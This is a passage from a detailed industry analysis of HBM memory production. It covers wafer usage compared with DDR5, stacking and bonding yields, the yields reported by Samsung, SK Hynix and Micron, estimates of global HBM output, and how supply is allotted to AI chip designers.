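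The table applies these yields to three Nvidia accelerators. The figure for Rubin Ultra assumes the twelve-layer stacks described earlier.

| Accelerator | HBM per GPU | Wafers per GPU, ratio of 3 | Wafers per GPU, ratio of 4 | Wafers per 72 GPUs, ratio of 3 | Wafers per 72 GPUs, ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra (HBM3E) | 288 GB | 0.41 | 0.54 | 29 | 39 |
| Rubin (HBM4) | 288 GB | 0.41 | 0.54 | 29 | 39 |
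| Rubin Ultra (HBM4E) | 768 GB | 1.1 | 1.4 | 78 | 104 |

The 29 wafers used to make the HBM in a Blackwell Ultra rack would have yielded about 62 TB of DDR5, enough for some 1,900 PCs with 32 GB each.

This can be checked against a remark by Sreeramaneni, who said that in a package with two GPU dies, the memory has about eight times the area of the GPUs and makes up around 90% of all the silicon. If each GPU die measures about 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that chip factories can print, the memory covers about 12,800 square millimetres. Spreading 288 GB over that area, which includes the base dies, gives 0.18 gigabits per square millimetre. With the same losses as before, a wafer would yield about 860 GB and each accelerator would need a third of a wafer. The two methods agree fairly well, though both probably overstate the wafers that the newest products need, because newer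 processes fit more bits on a wafer.

Buyers accept that HBM takes more wafers because each wafer supplies far more bandwidth than a wafer of ordinary memory. Micron said in 2024 that its HBM3E had more than 20 times the bandwidth of a standard DDR5 server module, which puts the module at about 60 GB a second. The 700 GB of HBM from one wafer makes nearly 20 stacks of 36 GB, which together move about 23 TB a second. The same wafer made into DDR5 fills about 33 modules of 64 GB, which together move about 2 TB a second. HBM thus provides a third of the gigabytes and around twelve times the bandwidth. The advantage falls to about six times with 32 GB modules, because the wafer fills twice as many of them and each has the same number of connections as a larger module.

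### Why newer generations use more

Each gain in bandwidth takes more die area, and Sreeramaneni expects the ratio to keep growing as bank counts, connection speeds, stack heights and die sizes increase. Asked whether newer parts narrow the gap, he said it was "definitely not getting better". Micron could close the gap by giving up performance, but it refuses to do so.

Samsung described the same trend when discussing its third-quarter results. Jaejoong Kim, its head of memory sales and marketing, said that HBM4E and HBM5 will have larger dies and noticeably more metal layers than earlier generations, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). Metal layers are the layers of wiring inside a single die, not the dies in a stack. Fewer large dies fit on a wafer, and each is more likely to contain a defect. Each additional metal layer requires more rounds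 of depositing, patterning and polishing, so a wafer spends longer in the factory. Kim called these changes, together with the shift of production lines from DRAM to HBM, a physical limit on supply.

HBM also tends to use an older process than the newest DDR5, which widens the gap in practice. Micron (2026) builds its HBM4 on a process called 1-beta, while its latest server modules use the newer 1-gamma. The next process, 1-delta, should fit about 25% more bits into the same area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron details ambitious DRAM and NAND roadmap*. If 1-gamma brought a similar gain over 1-beta, a ratio of three on the same process would become about 3.75 between Micron's current products. HBM4E will close this part of the gap when it moves to 1-gamma in 2027. TSMC will also make the HBM4E base die, so that die will no longer use Micron's wafers.

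A rising trade ratio doesn't necessarily mean fewer gigabytes of HBM per wafer. Micron plans to use 1-delta for HBM5 as well as for ordinary memory. Two steps of 25% each would raise the bits on a DDR5 wafer by 56%, so the ratio would have to climb from 3 to almost 4.7 before a wafer of HBM5 held less than a wafer of HBM3E does. But each wafer used for HBM would displace more DDR5 than it does now, so the loss would fall on ordinary memory.

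However, the gains in output per wafer from process improvements are shrinking. Micron cited this and the greater complexity of HBM4 and HBM4E as constraints on supply when it reported its results at the end of September 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *美光：2027、2028年記憶體更缺* (2026).

### How much of the world's DRAM wafers HBM takes

Two large figures for data centres' memory demand include ordinary memory, so they don't measure HBM's share of DRAM wafers. Data centres will use roughly 70% of the world's memory output in 2026, including the ordinary memory in their servers, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem* (2026) by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS also cites reports that OpenAI secured up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month for its Stargate data centres, about 40% of global output, but that number is an upper limit and the agreements cover DRAM in general.

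Sales figures allow a rough estimate of HBM's actual share of DRAM wafers. Micron put the HBM market at about $35 billion in 2025, and CSIS gives a projection of $223 billion for all memory sales that year, including flash storage. If DRAM made up 60% of that total, ordinary DRAM brought in about $99 billion after subtracting HBM. HBM cost four to five times as much per gigabyte as server DDR5 until late 2025, according to *Memory Wall Bottleneck* (2026) by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. At 4.5 times the price, $35 billion of HBM contains as many gigabytes as $7.8 billion of DDR5. At a trade ratio of three, it uses as many wafers as $23 billion of DDR5.

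That gives HBM about 7% of the bits and 19% of the wafers. If DRAM's share of the memory market was between 55% and 65%, and the price multiple was between four and five, HBM's share of wafers is between 16% and 23%.

For 2026, TrendForce forecast in January that HBM use would grow by more than 70%, and Micron expected the industry's total DRAM output to grow by around 20%, measured in bits. Applying these rates to the 2025 estimate raises HBM's share of wafers to about a quarter, while ordinary DRAM output still grows by about 16%. If HBM stayed at its 2025 level and the makers used the same wafers for DDR5, ordinary output would grow by about a third, so HBM's expansion in 2026 would use up roughly half the growth that ordinary memory could have had. This calculation assumes that makers can switch lines freely, so it probably somewhat overstates the loss.

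Micron expects HBM demand to grow faster than demand for ordinary DRAM until 2028 (鲍, 2026, *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*).

### Servers, phones and PCs

Demand for ordinary memory grew faster than 16%. Micron told investors in December 2025 that it could not meet demand in any market segment. By mid-2026, according to CSIS, SK Hynix had reportedly stopped taking new orders for its main memory products. Trade associations for carmakers, telecoms companies, medical device makers and retailers asked the US government in June to deal with the shortage.

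The makers have served data centres first, so consumer devices have lost the most. TrendForce first forecast 0.1% growth in smartphone production for 2026, but by mid-January it expected a 7% fall. It lowered its laptop forecast from 1.7% growth to a 5.4% fall, and warned of a 10.1% fall if memory prices did not ease. It also expected cheap phones to go back to 4 GB of memory. By the autumn, Samsung's analysts expected phone shipments to drop by more than 10%, and Gartner expected the same for PCs. Micron's phone and PC unit was its only one to ship less memory in the latest quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

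Firms that buy memory chips to build modules under their own brands are also badly placed. The chief executive of Apacer, one such firm, told investors that supply to these firms in 2027 could fall to 30% of the 2026 volume.

The trade ratio only partly explains the record PC memory prices of 2026, which Tom's Hardware attributes to it. TrendForce attributes the shortage to demand from ordinary servers as well as AI, and says memory makers are moving their most advanced capacity to server DRAM as well as HBM. The industry also entered the boom with less capacity. Micron said in 2024 that it would end that fiscal year with over 10% fewer DRAM wafers than at its 2022 peak because it had reused old equipment to upgrade its lines, and it believed its competitors had done much the same.

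Makers can also move wafers back to ordinary memory. At a trade ratio of three, HBM has to sell for three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5 to earn the same revenue from a wafer, and for more than that to cover the cost of its extra manufacturing steps. DDR5 prices rose so fast in 2026 that HBM3E no longer clearly sold for enough, and TrendForce reported in January that some suppliers were shifting capacity to DDR5.

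### AI servers need ordinary memory too

Some of the DDR5 that HBM displaces would have gone into AI data centres. TechInsights argues in *System Memory is No Longer an Afterthought in AI Server Design* (2026) that very long contexts, agents and thousands of simultaneous sessions have made ordinary DDR memory a main constraint on inference server design. According to TrendForce, cloud companies also planned to buy much more DDR5 in 2026 as they added general servers to support inference. Agents add to this demand because the tools they call mostly run on ordinary processors with ordinary memory.

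The rack serving Kimi K2.6 in the previous section had 5,900 sessions open, most of them waiting for tools or people. Their caches needed 26 TB, but the rack had only 12.9 TB of HBM to spare. At the yields assumed above, storing the other 13 TB would take about 19 wafers of HBM or about six of DDR5. Idle caches need little bandwidth, so DDR5 is a much better use of wafers for them, as long as the connection to it can load the caches back quickly enough.

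## Why is HBM hard to make without defects?

After building a DRAM wafer, an HBM maker still has to drill it, thin it, cut it into dies, stack the dies and test the stack. Every step ruins some silicon, which raises the trade ratio. Failures in the late steps waste the most because when a stack fails, its good dies are lost too.

### Vias, thinning and bumps

If the metal that fills a via leaves a gap, the via conducts badly or not at all.

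Grinding the dies thin also makes them warp and break more easily, as Patel and colleagues note. A twelve-layer HBM3E stack has to fit thirteen dies into 720 micrometres, which leaves about 55 micrometres for each die and the gap above it. A sixteen-layer HBM4 stack has to fit seventeen dies into 775 micrometres, which leaves about 46. The inner dies are thinner than these averages because the top die has to be thick enough to survive later handling.

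The bumps on the thinned wafer are only about 40 micrometres apart. One missing or misshapen bump can break a connection, so makers check the bumps with optical inspection machines.

Power delivery is also a problem, and it explains why so many HBM dies fail before stacking even though each connection runs at a modest speed. Current for the top layers passes through the vias of every layer below and loses voltage on the way. Refresh, the constant rewriting of the leaky memory cells, draws a lot of current. For HBM3E, SK Hynix placed power vias all around the die instead of in two banks. According to Patel and colleagues, this raised the number of vias almost sixfold and cut the voltage loss on one supply line by up to 75%.

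### How the losses multiply

A stack works only if every layer works. If the layers fail independently of each other, the share of good stacks is:

good stacks = (success rate per layer) ^ (number of layers)

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

Patel and colleagues use the same rule but report 87% for twelve layers at 99% each, when the correct product is 89%. The wafer estimate in the previous section used their 87%. Correcting it lowers the estimate's factor for failed stacks only slightly, from 1.15 to 1.13.

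Taller stacks fail more often than the rule predicts because small flaws add up. A slight tilt in one die is harmless, but the same tilt in several dies can leave the upper layers too uneven to bond. Nvidia's reported retreat from sixteen layers to twelve for Rubin Ultra fits this pattern. If each layer succeeded 99% of the time at any height, using sixteen layers instead of twelve would ruin only about four more stacks in a hundred, which hardly seems enough to change Nvidia's plans.

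### Testing and repair

The table assumes that the maker stacks only dies that have already passed a test. Without that test the business would be hopeless. If 80% of the dies on a wafer were good and the maker stacked them blindly, only 7% of twelve-layer stacks would contain no bad die. With testing, each bad die costs one die and nothing more, so the losses on the wafer count once instead of twelve times:

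cumulative yield = good dies on the wafer × good stacks × share passing the final test

With 80% good dies, 99% success per layer and 98% passing at the end, the cumulative yield is about 69%.

The first test can't catch every defect, because the lower ends of the vias stay buried until the maker thins the wafer, and grinding and sawing can damage a die that has already passed. If 1% of the dies that pass are bad and 1% of bonds fail, each layer succeeds only about 98% of the time, and the yield of finished stacks drops from the 99% row of the table to the 98% row.

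Repair raises the yield. DRAM makers build spare rows and columns of cells into every die and switch them in where a test finds a fault, and HBM can have spare vias for the same purpose. If 2% of layers have a fault and repair fixes half of them, the yield of twelve-layer stacks rises from 78% to 89%. Repairing one layer in a hundred saves more than ten stacks in a hundred, so spare circuits are worth some extra die area.

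### Joining the layers

SK Hynix uses mass reflow with moulded underfill. It stacks the dies, melts the bumps of a whole batch of stacks in one heating step, then fills the gaps with a liquid moulding compound. Samsung and Micron put a non-conductive film between the dies and bond each layer separately with heat and pressure (thermal compression).

The main advantage of thermal compression is that pressure holds thin dies flat while the joints form, but that pressure can also crush bumps. SK Hynix avoids this damage and can add dummy bumps, which carry no signal but conduct heat out of the stack. The compound it developed with the Japanese materials firm Namics also conducts heat better than the film. Removing heat is important because a hot DRAM cell leaks charge faster and needs more frequent refreshing, which produces more heat.

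The methods differ most in speed. A twelve-layer stack with film needs twelve cycles of heat and pressure, while a single reflow can process many stacks at once. SK Hynix still does some work die by die, though. It also buys thermal compression machines, and it has to place each die to within a few micrometres or less.

Hybrid bonding joins the metal pads of neighbouring dies directly, without bumps. This saves the height of the bumps and improves power use and heat flow. But the surfaces have to be almost perfectly clean and flat, and Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that acceptable yields were extremely difficult and expensive even when joining two layers. HBM also doesn't need the very dense connections that hybrid bonding makes possible.

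| | Reflow with moulded underfill | Thermal compression with film | Hybrid bonding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | SK Hynix | Samsung, Micron | All three, in development |
| Heat | Better than film | Film holds heat in | Best, with no gap between dies |
| Warping | Needs other controls | Pressure keeps dies flat | Needs very flat dies |
| Stack height | Bumps take up room | Bumps take up room | Room for more layers |
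| Output per machine | High, many stacks per heating step | Low, one cycle per layer | Low so far |

The industry postponed hybrid bonding by allowing taller stacks. At 775 micrometres, sixteen layers fit with bumps. Twenty layers would need still thinner dies and smaller gaps, or no bumps. A further increase in height would need thicker processor wafers, which chip factories' machines don't accept. Samsung has promoted hybrid bonding the most. Patel and colleagues see this as a sign that the company is trying to catch up, and note that its most aggressive plans have tended to fail in execution.

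### The final test and the customer's approval

The maker tests each finished stack before shipping it. Once a stack is on the interposer, a fault in it can lead to the loss of the processor next to it as well. Some faults still get through or develop later. According to Patel and colleagues, HBM is the leading cause of GPU failures in large data centres.

A customer then has to qualify the product by testing samples with its own accelerators. The maker can't sell in volume until the stack meets the customer's limits on speed, heat, power and reliability. Samsung's HBM4E reportedly passed at Nvidia about four months after the first samples. SK Hynix's HBM4E was still going through qualification in late October, according to 董's (2026) report on the company's call with analysts, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*.

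A maker with working factories can still be shut out of the largest part of the HBM market if its memory fails Nvidia's qualification tests. Reuters reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that Samsung's HBM had failed those tests because of heat and power consumption, which Samsung denied. Korean newspapers did not report Nvidia's approval of Samsung's twelve-layer HBM3E until September 2025, a year after SK Hynix started mass-producing its own.

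### How the makers have done

Samsung recovered with HBM4. It was the first of the three memory makers to mass-produce it, and more than 80% of the dies from its newest DRAM process, 1c, were already good early in 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름*. 강 (2026), in *삼성 HBM4 수율 80%···'기술 추격'서 '물량 공세'로*, credits the improvement since then to cooperation between Samsung's divisions, which handle the whole process in-house. The industry had expected Samsung to reach 80% for HBM4 only around the end of the year, according to 第一财经's *三星电子HBM4近期良率据悉已达80%* (2026), but Korean reports put it at that level in August. Wang (2026), in *Samsung HBM4 yield nears 80%*, puts it close to 80%.

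SK hynix kept the largest share of HBM sales but was slower with HBM4, which it began shipping in earnest only in the third quarter of 2026. SK hynix (2026) expects HBM4 to become its main product in the fourth quarter. It told analysts that it had raised its HBM4 yield target after beating the plan, and that HBM3E yield had exceeded what it expected from a mature product. According to 이 (2026), in *[컨콜] SK하이닉스 "HBM 적층 단수 하향, 주문이 공급 2배 상회 영향*, the company's back-end yield figure covers bumping, stacking and the final test together.

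Micron skipped standard HBM3 and went straight to HBM3E. Patel and colleagues attribute this surprising jump to Micron's work on vias and power delivery, the same problem that SK Hynix addressed with extra vias. Micron claimed 30% lower power consumption than its rivals, but nobody had verified this when Patel and colleagues wrote.

### The published yields

Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix publishes its HBM4 yield. Almost all the figures come from the Korean press, which seldom identifies its sources. 조, in *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다*, puts SK Hynix's yield in the 60% range and defines this as the share of product that survives every stage, from making the DRAM to the final test. Six days later, 杨 (2026), in *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%*, relayed a figure above 70% from the newspaper Chosun Biz.

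| Maker and product | Date | Yield | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix HBM3E | May 2024 | Close to the target of 80% | Company executive, to the Financial Times |
| SK Hynix HBM3E | October 2026 | Above planned mature yield, no number | Company statement |
| SK Hynix HBM4 | October 2026 | Above plan, no number | Company statement |
| SK Hynix HBM4 | 6 November 2026 | Mid-60s, all stages | Press, 조 |
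| SK Hynix HBM4 | 12 November 2026 | Above 70% | Press, 杨 |
| Samsung HBM4 | February 2026 | Below 60% | Press, 第一财经 |
| Samsung HBM4 | July 2026 | About 70% | Press, 권 |
| Samsung HBM4 | August 2026 | About 80% | Press, 第一财经 |

Samsung's own documents mention only a "stable" yield, according to the stock-market article *SK Hynix Aktie Prognose* (2026), which also cites industry estimates of around 80% for SK Hynix. *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%* (Chen, 2026) reports a yield above 70% in internal reliability tests, but these are weak evidence of the yield in mass production.

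Samsung's large apparent lead over SK Hynix is doubtful because the reports of 80% don't define the yield. If it covered every stage, Samsung would need about 90% good dies and 99% success per layer. That is possible, but it would be a very steep rise from below 60% in six months. If it covered only the stages after the wafer, and 80% of the dies were good, the cumulative yield would be 64%, almost exactly what 조 reports for SK Hynix, so the two companies may be much closer than they appear. SK Hynix's apparent jump from the mid-60s to above 70% within a week also looks more like two sources with different information than a real improvement.

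### How much more output better yield could bring

Output rises in proportion to yield, so the gain from a given improvement depends on the starting point.

| Cumulative yield now | Gain at 80% | Gain at 90% | Gain at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 23% | 38% | 54% |
| 70% | 14% | 29% | 43% |
| 80% | – | 13% | 25% |

A yield of 90% is probably near the practical limit for twelve layers, because reaching it requires about 95% good dies, 99.5% success per layer, and almost no losses at the final test.

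If HBM4 yields are 70% at SK Hynix and Micron and 80% at Samsung, bringing all three to 90% would add roughly 23% to industry output. If Samsung's yield is 65%, the gain would be about 32%. These estimates weight the makers by their HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which Counterpoint Research put at 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. The 70% yield for Micron is a guess, and HBM3E has less room to improve.

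Better yields would add a lot of memory with little new equipment, but they would not end the shortage. SK Hynix says customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply. If its yield started at 65%, raising it to 100% would increase output by only about half.

The effect of better yield also depends on the production stage. *Samsung вложит $34 млрд в производство памяти HBM* (2026) describes packaging as one of the limits on finished HBM. If the stacking lines are already full, better wafer yield produces extra dies that they cannot stack, while fewer stacking failures immediately increase the output of finished memory.

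New generations of HBM undo part of the gain in yield. If SK Hynix's yield is 80% on HBM3E and 70% on HBM4, every wafer it moves from HBM3E to HBM4 produces an eighth fewer good dies in finished stacks. HBM4E will probably start with a low yield too.

Shorter stacks get more out of the same dies. Some customers are asking for eight layers instead of twelve. SK Hynix says this is because supply is scarce and they want more stacks so that they can build more accelerators. SK Hynix has an interest in that explanation, but the arithmetic supports it. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time, 96 good dies make about seven working twelve-layer stacks or eleven working eight-layer ones. A stack's bandwidth doesn't depend on its height, so the shorter stacks provide about 56% more bandwidth in total. An eight-layer HBM4E stack would hold 32 GB, not much less than the 36 GB of twelve-layer HBM4, because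 each HBM4E die holds a third more. For the shorter stacks, SK Hynix has to supply 50% more base dies and put more stacks through its back-end lines, which it says its production plans already include.

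## How much HBM is made, and who gets it?

The best estimate of HBM output from the available figures is about 1.3 exabytes (1.3 billion gigabytes) in 2024, 2.2 in 2025 and 3.7 in 2026. Almost all of the 2025 output went to four American chip designers. Estimates of output have to start from the size of the market in dollars, because the three makers do not regularly report how many gigabytes of HBM they ship and seldom report what they earn from it.

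### Gigabytes, stacks and wafers

Micron put the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for tracking AI chip components cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $36 billion for 2025. Dividing market revenue by the average price per gigabyte gives the volume, and there are three ways to estimate that price for 2025.

- Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H200, which has 141 GB of HBM, costs $3,480 to make. At Epoch AI's wafer prices, with about 40 good processor dies and 30 packages per wafer, everything except the HBM comes to roughly $1,200. That leaves about $16 per gigabyte.
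- Epoch AI's shipment figures imply that Amazon used the HBM for about 1.2 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, at 96 GB each, and spent about 6% of the $35 billion on it. That works out at $18 per gigabyte.
- An earlier section estimated from TrendForce's price ratio that HBM made up about 7% of all DRAM bits in 2025. The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, quoted by TrendForce (2025), puts world DRAM output at 40 exabytes in 2026. If output grew 20% that year, as Micron expected, it was about 33 exabytes in 2025, and 7% of that is 2.3 exabytes, or $15 per gigabyte.

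The first two results depend on Epoch AI's price assumptions, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The third uses different data. At $16 per gigabyte, the makers sold about 2.2 exabytes in 2025.

The 2024 estimate assumes $14 per gigabyte, because more of that year's HBM was older, cheaper types. The 2026 estimate applies TrendForce's forecast of 70% growth to the 2025 figure. That estimate may be low, since TrendForce has repeatedly raised its shipment forecasts, according to its *2Q26 HBM Market Dynamics and Forecast* (2026). In dollars, the 2026 estimate ranges from $49 billion, based on the 40% yearly growth that Micron forecast in December 2025, to $60 billion, which assumes 70% more memory at unchanged prices.

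| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | $18 billion | $35 billion | $49–60 billion |
| Memory | 1.3 EB (1.1–1.5) | 2.2 EB (1.9–2.5) | 3.7 EB (3.3–4.3) |
| Assumed average stack | 20 GB | 28 GB | 33 GB |
| Stacks | 65 million | 80 million | 110 million |
| Wafers a month | 150,000–250,000 | 260,000–430,000 | 440,000–560,000 |

The 2026 output would fill nearly 13 million Rubin GPUs.

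The wafer figures are the least certain. The lower ends are based on 700 GB of HBM per wafer, the yield calculated earlier for a trade ratio of three. The upper ends for 2025 and 2026 are HBM's estimated share of DRAM wafers, 19% and then about 25%, multiplied by the world's total, which is also uncertain. Samsung makes 650,000 to 700,000 DRAM wafers a month, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026), and earned 39% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter, which suggests about 1.7 million a month for the whole industry. The reported OpenAI agreement for 900,000 wafers, supposedly 40% of world output, implies 2.25 million. The upper ends use this larger total and are probably too high, because makers build HBM on newer lines that get more bits than average from each wafer. The upper end for 2024 is the 2025 figure scaled down by volume.

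Two published figures differ from these estimates. TelecomLead's *HBM to double DRAM share by 2025 amid oversupply concerns* reported an early TrendForce forecast that HBM would make up 10% of DRAM bits and over 30% of DRAM revenue in 2025. Ten percent would have been about 3.3 exabytes. But HBM's share of revenue was nearer 26%, and Samsung, which had been expected to supply much of the growth, was late to win Nvidia's approval, so the forecast was probably too high on volume as well.

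Commercial Times, on the other hand, estimates that AI will use the equivalent of nearly 20% of DRAM output in 2026, counting each gigabyte of HBM as four gigabytes of ordinary memory. Twenty percent of 40 exabytes is 8 exabytes, and dividing by four gives at most 2 exabytes of HBM, less than the estimate for 2025. That is hard to believe in a year when all three makers were expanding HBM production.

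### Why dollar figures mislead

Memory prices rose so fast in 2026 that revenue is a poor guide to volume. In the third quarter, the industry's DRAM revenue was nearly five times as high as a year earlier, but makers shipped only 4% more bits, according to Counterpoint Research's figures in TecnoAndroid's *CXMT scende al 9% nelle DRAM, Samsung accelera sulla produzione* (2026). In the spring, Micron's DRAM revenue rose 67% in one quarter while its prices rose about 60% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*), so it shipped only about 4% more memory.

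HBM prices did not rise with other DRAM prices. They were lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before, because HBM3E was getting cheaper and HBM4 arrived late. SK Hynix's share of all DRAM revenue fell from 39% to 26% in a year, largely because HBM makes up more of its sales than of its rivals'. It had also signed long-term contracts early in the boom, with ceilings that kept its prices below the market.

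HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell over the year from the third quarter of 2025, while its share of wafers rose. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM market was worth $9.5 billion in that quarter. This was 23% of total DRAM revenue, which TrendForce put at $41.4 billion, according to ZDNet Korea's *SK하이닉스, 3분기 연속 D램 점유율 1위 수성* (2025). A year later, total DRAM revenue was around $200 billion. HBM could hardly have brought in more than $20 billion of that, so its share had fallen to a tenth or less.

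By then DRAM cost on average about €1.70 per gigabit, or $15 per gigabyte, nearly the same as HBM. Since HBM takes at least three times as many wafers per gigabyte, makers were earning about a third as much from a wafer of HBM as from a wafer of ordinary memory. They have therefore raised their HBM prices for 2027. TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026) expected prices to rise several-fold, and the investment bank Macquarie expects them to more than double, according to UDN's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026).

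A doubling of prices alone would take the HBM market past $100 billion in 2027, even if supply did not grow. In December 2025, Micron expected the market to reach that size in 2028, according to moomoo's *Micron Q1 FY2026 earnings conference call*. Dividing 2027 revenue by the 2025 price would therefore overestimate supply by a factor of two or more.

### The makers' shares

SK Hynix makes about half of all HBM, Samsung about a third and Micron most of the rest. The figures for individual quarters are less reliable than they look. The first row of the table comes from DonanımHaber's *HBM4’ü deneyen müşterilerden açıklama*, which cites Counterpoint. The bank Nomura puts SK Hynix's share of the market at almost half for the third quarter of 2026, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). Samsung believes that its share of HBM has caught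 up with its share of all DRAM, according to 이 (2026), *삼성전자 "내년 실적 올해 넘는다"…HBM 완판에 2028년까지 공급난 전망*. Counterpoint put Samsung's DRAM share at 38% in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 53% | 35% | 11% | Counterpoint estimate |
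| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% | Counterpoint estimate |
| Q3 2026 | Almost half | About 38% | About 13%, the remainder | Nomura estimate, Samsung statement |

The 11% share given for Micron in 2025 conflicts with Micron's accounts. Micron reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for June to August 2025, about 21% of Epoch AI's figure of $9.5 billion for the whole market in the third quarter. If $2 billion were 11% of the market, the market would have been worth $18 billion that quarter, half the total for the year. Micron's share was probably close to a fifth.

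The 13% share left for Micron in the third quarter of 2026 also looks too low. S&P Global reports that Micron began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Rubin in March, and that these shipments were growing about twice as fast as those of its twelve-layer HBM3E had. Samsung may be counting its share differently from Counterpoint.

In 2024, SK Hynix and Samsung together made about 90% of the world's HBM. Micron's quarterly HBM revenue first passed $1 billion in the winter of 2024–25, when the whole market was worth about $7 billion a quarter.

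If this year's 3.7 exabytes were split according to each maker's share of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix would account for about 1.8 exabytes, Samsung 1.2 and Micron 0.7. A maker that sells more of the cheaper generations ships more gigabytes than its revenue share suggests. HBM4 already brings in about 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue, a larger share than at SK Hynix.

### Who buys it

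Epoch AI has published the most detailed public estimate of where HBM goes. It covers the four largest designers of AI chips: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Google and Amazon use outside partners to get their chips made, but Epoch AI counts the memory in those chips as Google's and Amazon's.

The method begins with the number of chips of each type that each designer sold in a quarter, most of which Epoch AI works out from company revenue. A chip takes about eight weeks to go from packaging to sale, so Epoch AI assigns two thirds of its HBM to the quarter before the sale and one third to the quarter of the sale. It then adds chips that used HBM but do not appear in sales: finished and half-finished stock, and chips that export rules left unsold. The HBM bill for each chip type is:

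HBM spending = (chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte) ÷ packaging yield

Epoch AI divides by packaging yield because the HBM in a failed package is lost. It then divides each designer's spending by the size of the whole market to get that designer's share. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs to produce a range for each result.

The four designers spent about $12.1 billion on HBM in 2024 and $31.5 billion in 2025. Their share of the market rose from 66% in 2024 to about 90% in 2025, and was 97% in the last quarter. TrendForce's estimates, which Epoch AI uses as a check, put their 2025 share at 95%.

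| Designer | 2025 spending | Share, Epoch AI | Share, TrendForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $24.3 billion | 69% | 68% |
| Google | $2.8 billion | 8% | 9% |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 7% | 10% |
| Amazon | $2.1 billion | 6% | 8% |
| Everyone else | $3.5 billion | 10% | 5% |

The spending figures for Google, AMD, Amazon and everyone else are the shares multiplied by the $35 billion market.

Nvidia's share of HBM grew fastest, from about 45% at the start of 2024 to more than 75% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). It grew because Nvidia's newer chips carry far more memory and because US export controls pushed Chinese buyers out of the market, which left more HBM for everyone else.

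The figure for the last quarter is the least certain. Epoch AI inferred part of it from the stock on Nvidia's balance sheet in late January 2026, which includes some HBM that Nvidia bought after the quarter ended. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials, and Epoch AI assumes that about half of the part meant for AI chips was HBM. If HBM was actually 30% of that part, the four designers' share for the quarter would be about 93%; if it was 70%, they would have bought more HBM than Epoch AI thinks existed. The annual figures are more reliable, since the four used more HBM in 2025 than the industry made in only about 5% of the 10,000 runs.

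Epoch AI probably understates Google's and Amazon's use, because their partners hold unfinished stock that it cannot see.

HBM that a chip designer has bought may not be in use. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, apparently for Chinese customers. At 141 GB each, they held about 0.1 exabytes, or nearly 5% of the HBM made that year.

According to TrendForce, growth in HBM demand in 2026 has come mostly from custom chips like Google's and Amazon's, though Nvidia remains the largest buyer. Nvidia's share could therefore fall below its 2025 peak. TrendForce expects Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to add to demand in 2027.

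### How the makers allot the supply

Until recently, each maker settled the volume and price of the coming year's HBM sales with each large customer in one round of talks in the autumn. By October 2025, Samsung had its orders for 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics sets new sales record in Q3 on chip boom*, and by December Micron had agreed on price and volume for its entire 2026 HBM output. The talks for 2027 began much earlier, in the second quarter of 2026.

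Yearly HBM prices can change after they are agreed. Buyers had expected HBM3E to become cheaper in 2026, and some had contracts that assumed it would. But by December 2025, the makers could earn about as much from DDR5, and they used this to reopen the lower-priced contracts, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025). TrendForce changed its forecast to a slight rise in HBM3E prices, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025).

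During 2026 the makers added long-term agreements, usually for five years. Micron has disclosed the most about its terms. By June it had signed 16 agreements, with four of the largest cloud companies, some mid-sized technology firms and nine car-industry suppliers. Under these "take-or-pay" contracts, a customer pays for the agreed volume whether or not it wants the memory. As security, the customers provided $18 billion in cash and $4 billion in letters of credit.

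Each contract sets a maximum and a minimum price. The maximum is roughly the market price of DRAM in the second quarter of 2026. The minimum should give Micron a better gross margin than its best quarter in any earlier boom, which was just over 60%. Micron's margin in its latest quarter at the time was 85%, so costs were about 15% of the price. If costs stay the same, a price about 40% as high would give a margin of 62%. The customer can therefore expect to pay between about 40% and 100% of the mid-2026 price.

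Micron had 26 such agreements by the end of September, some running to 2031. The customers' security had grown to $32 billion, and contracted future sales had grown to about $150 billion, according to The Standard's *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*.

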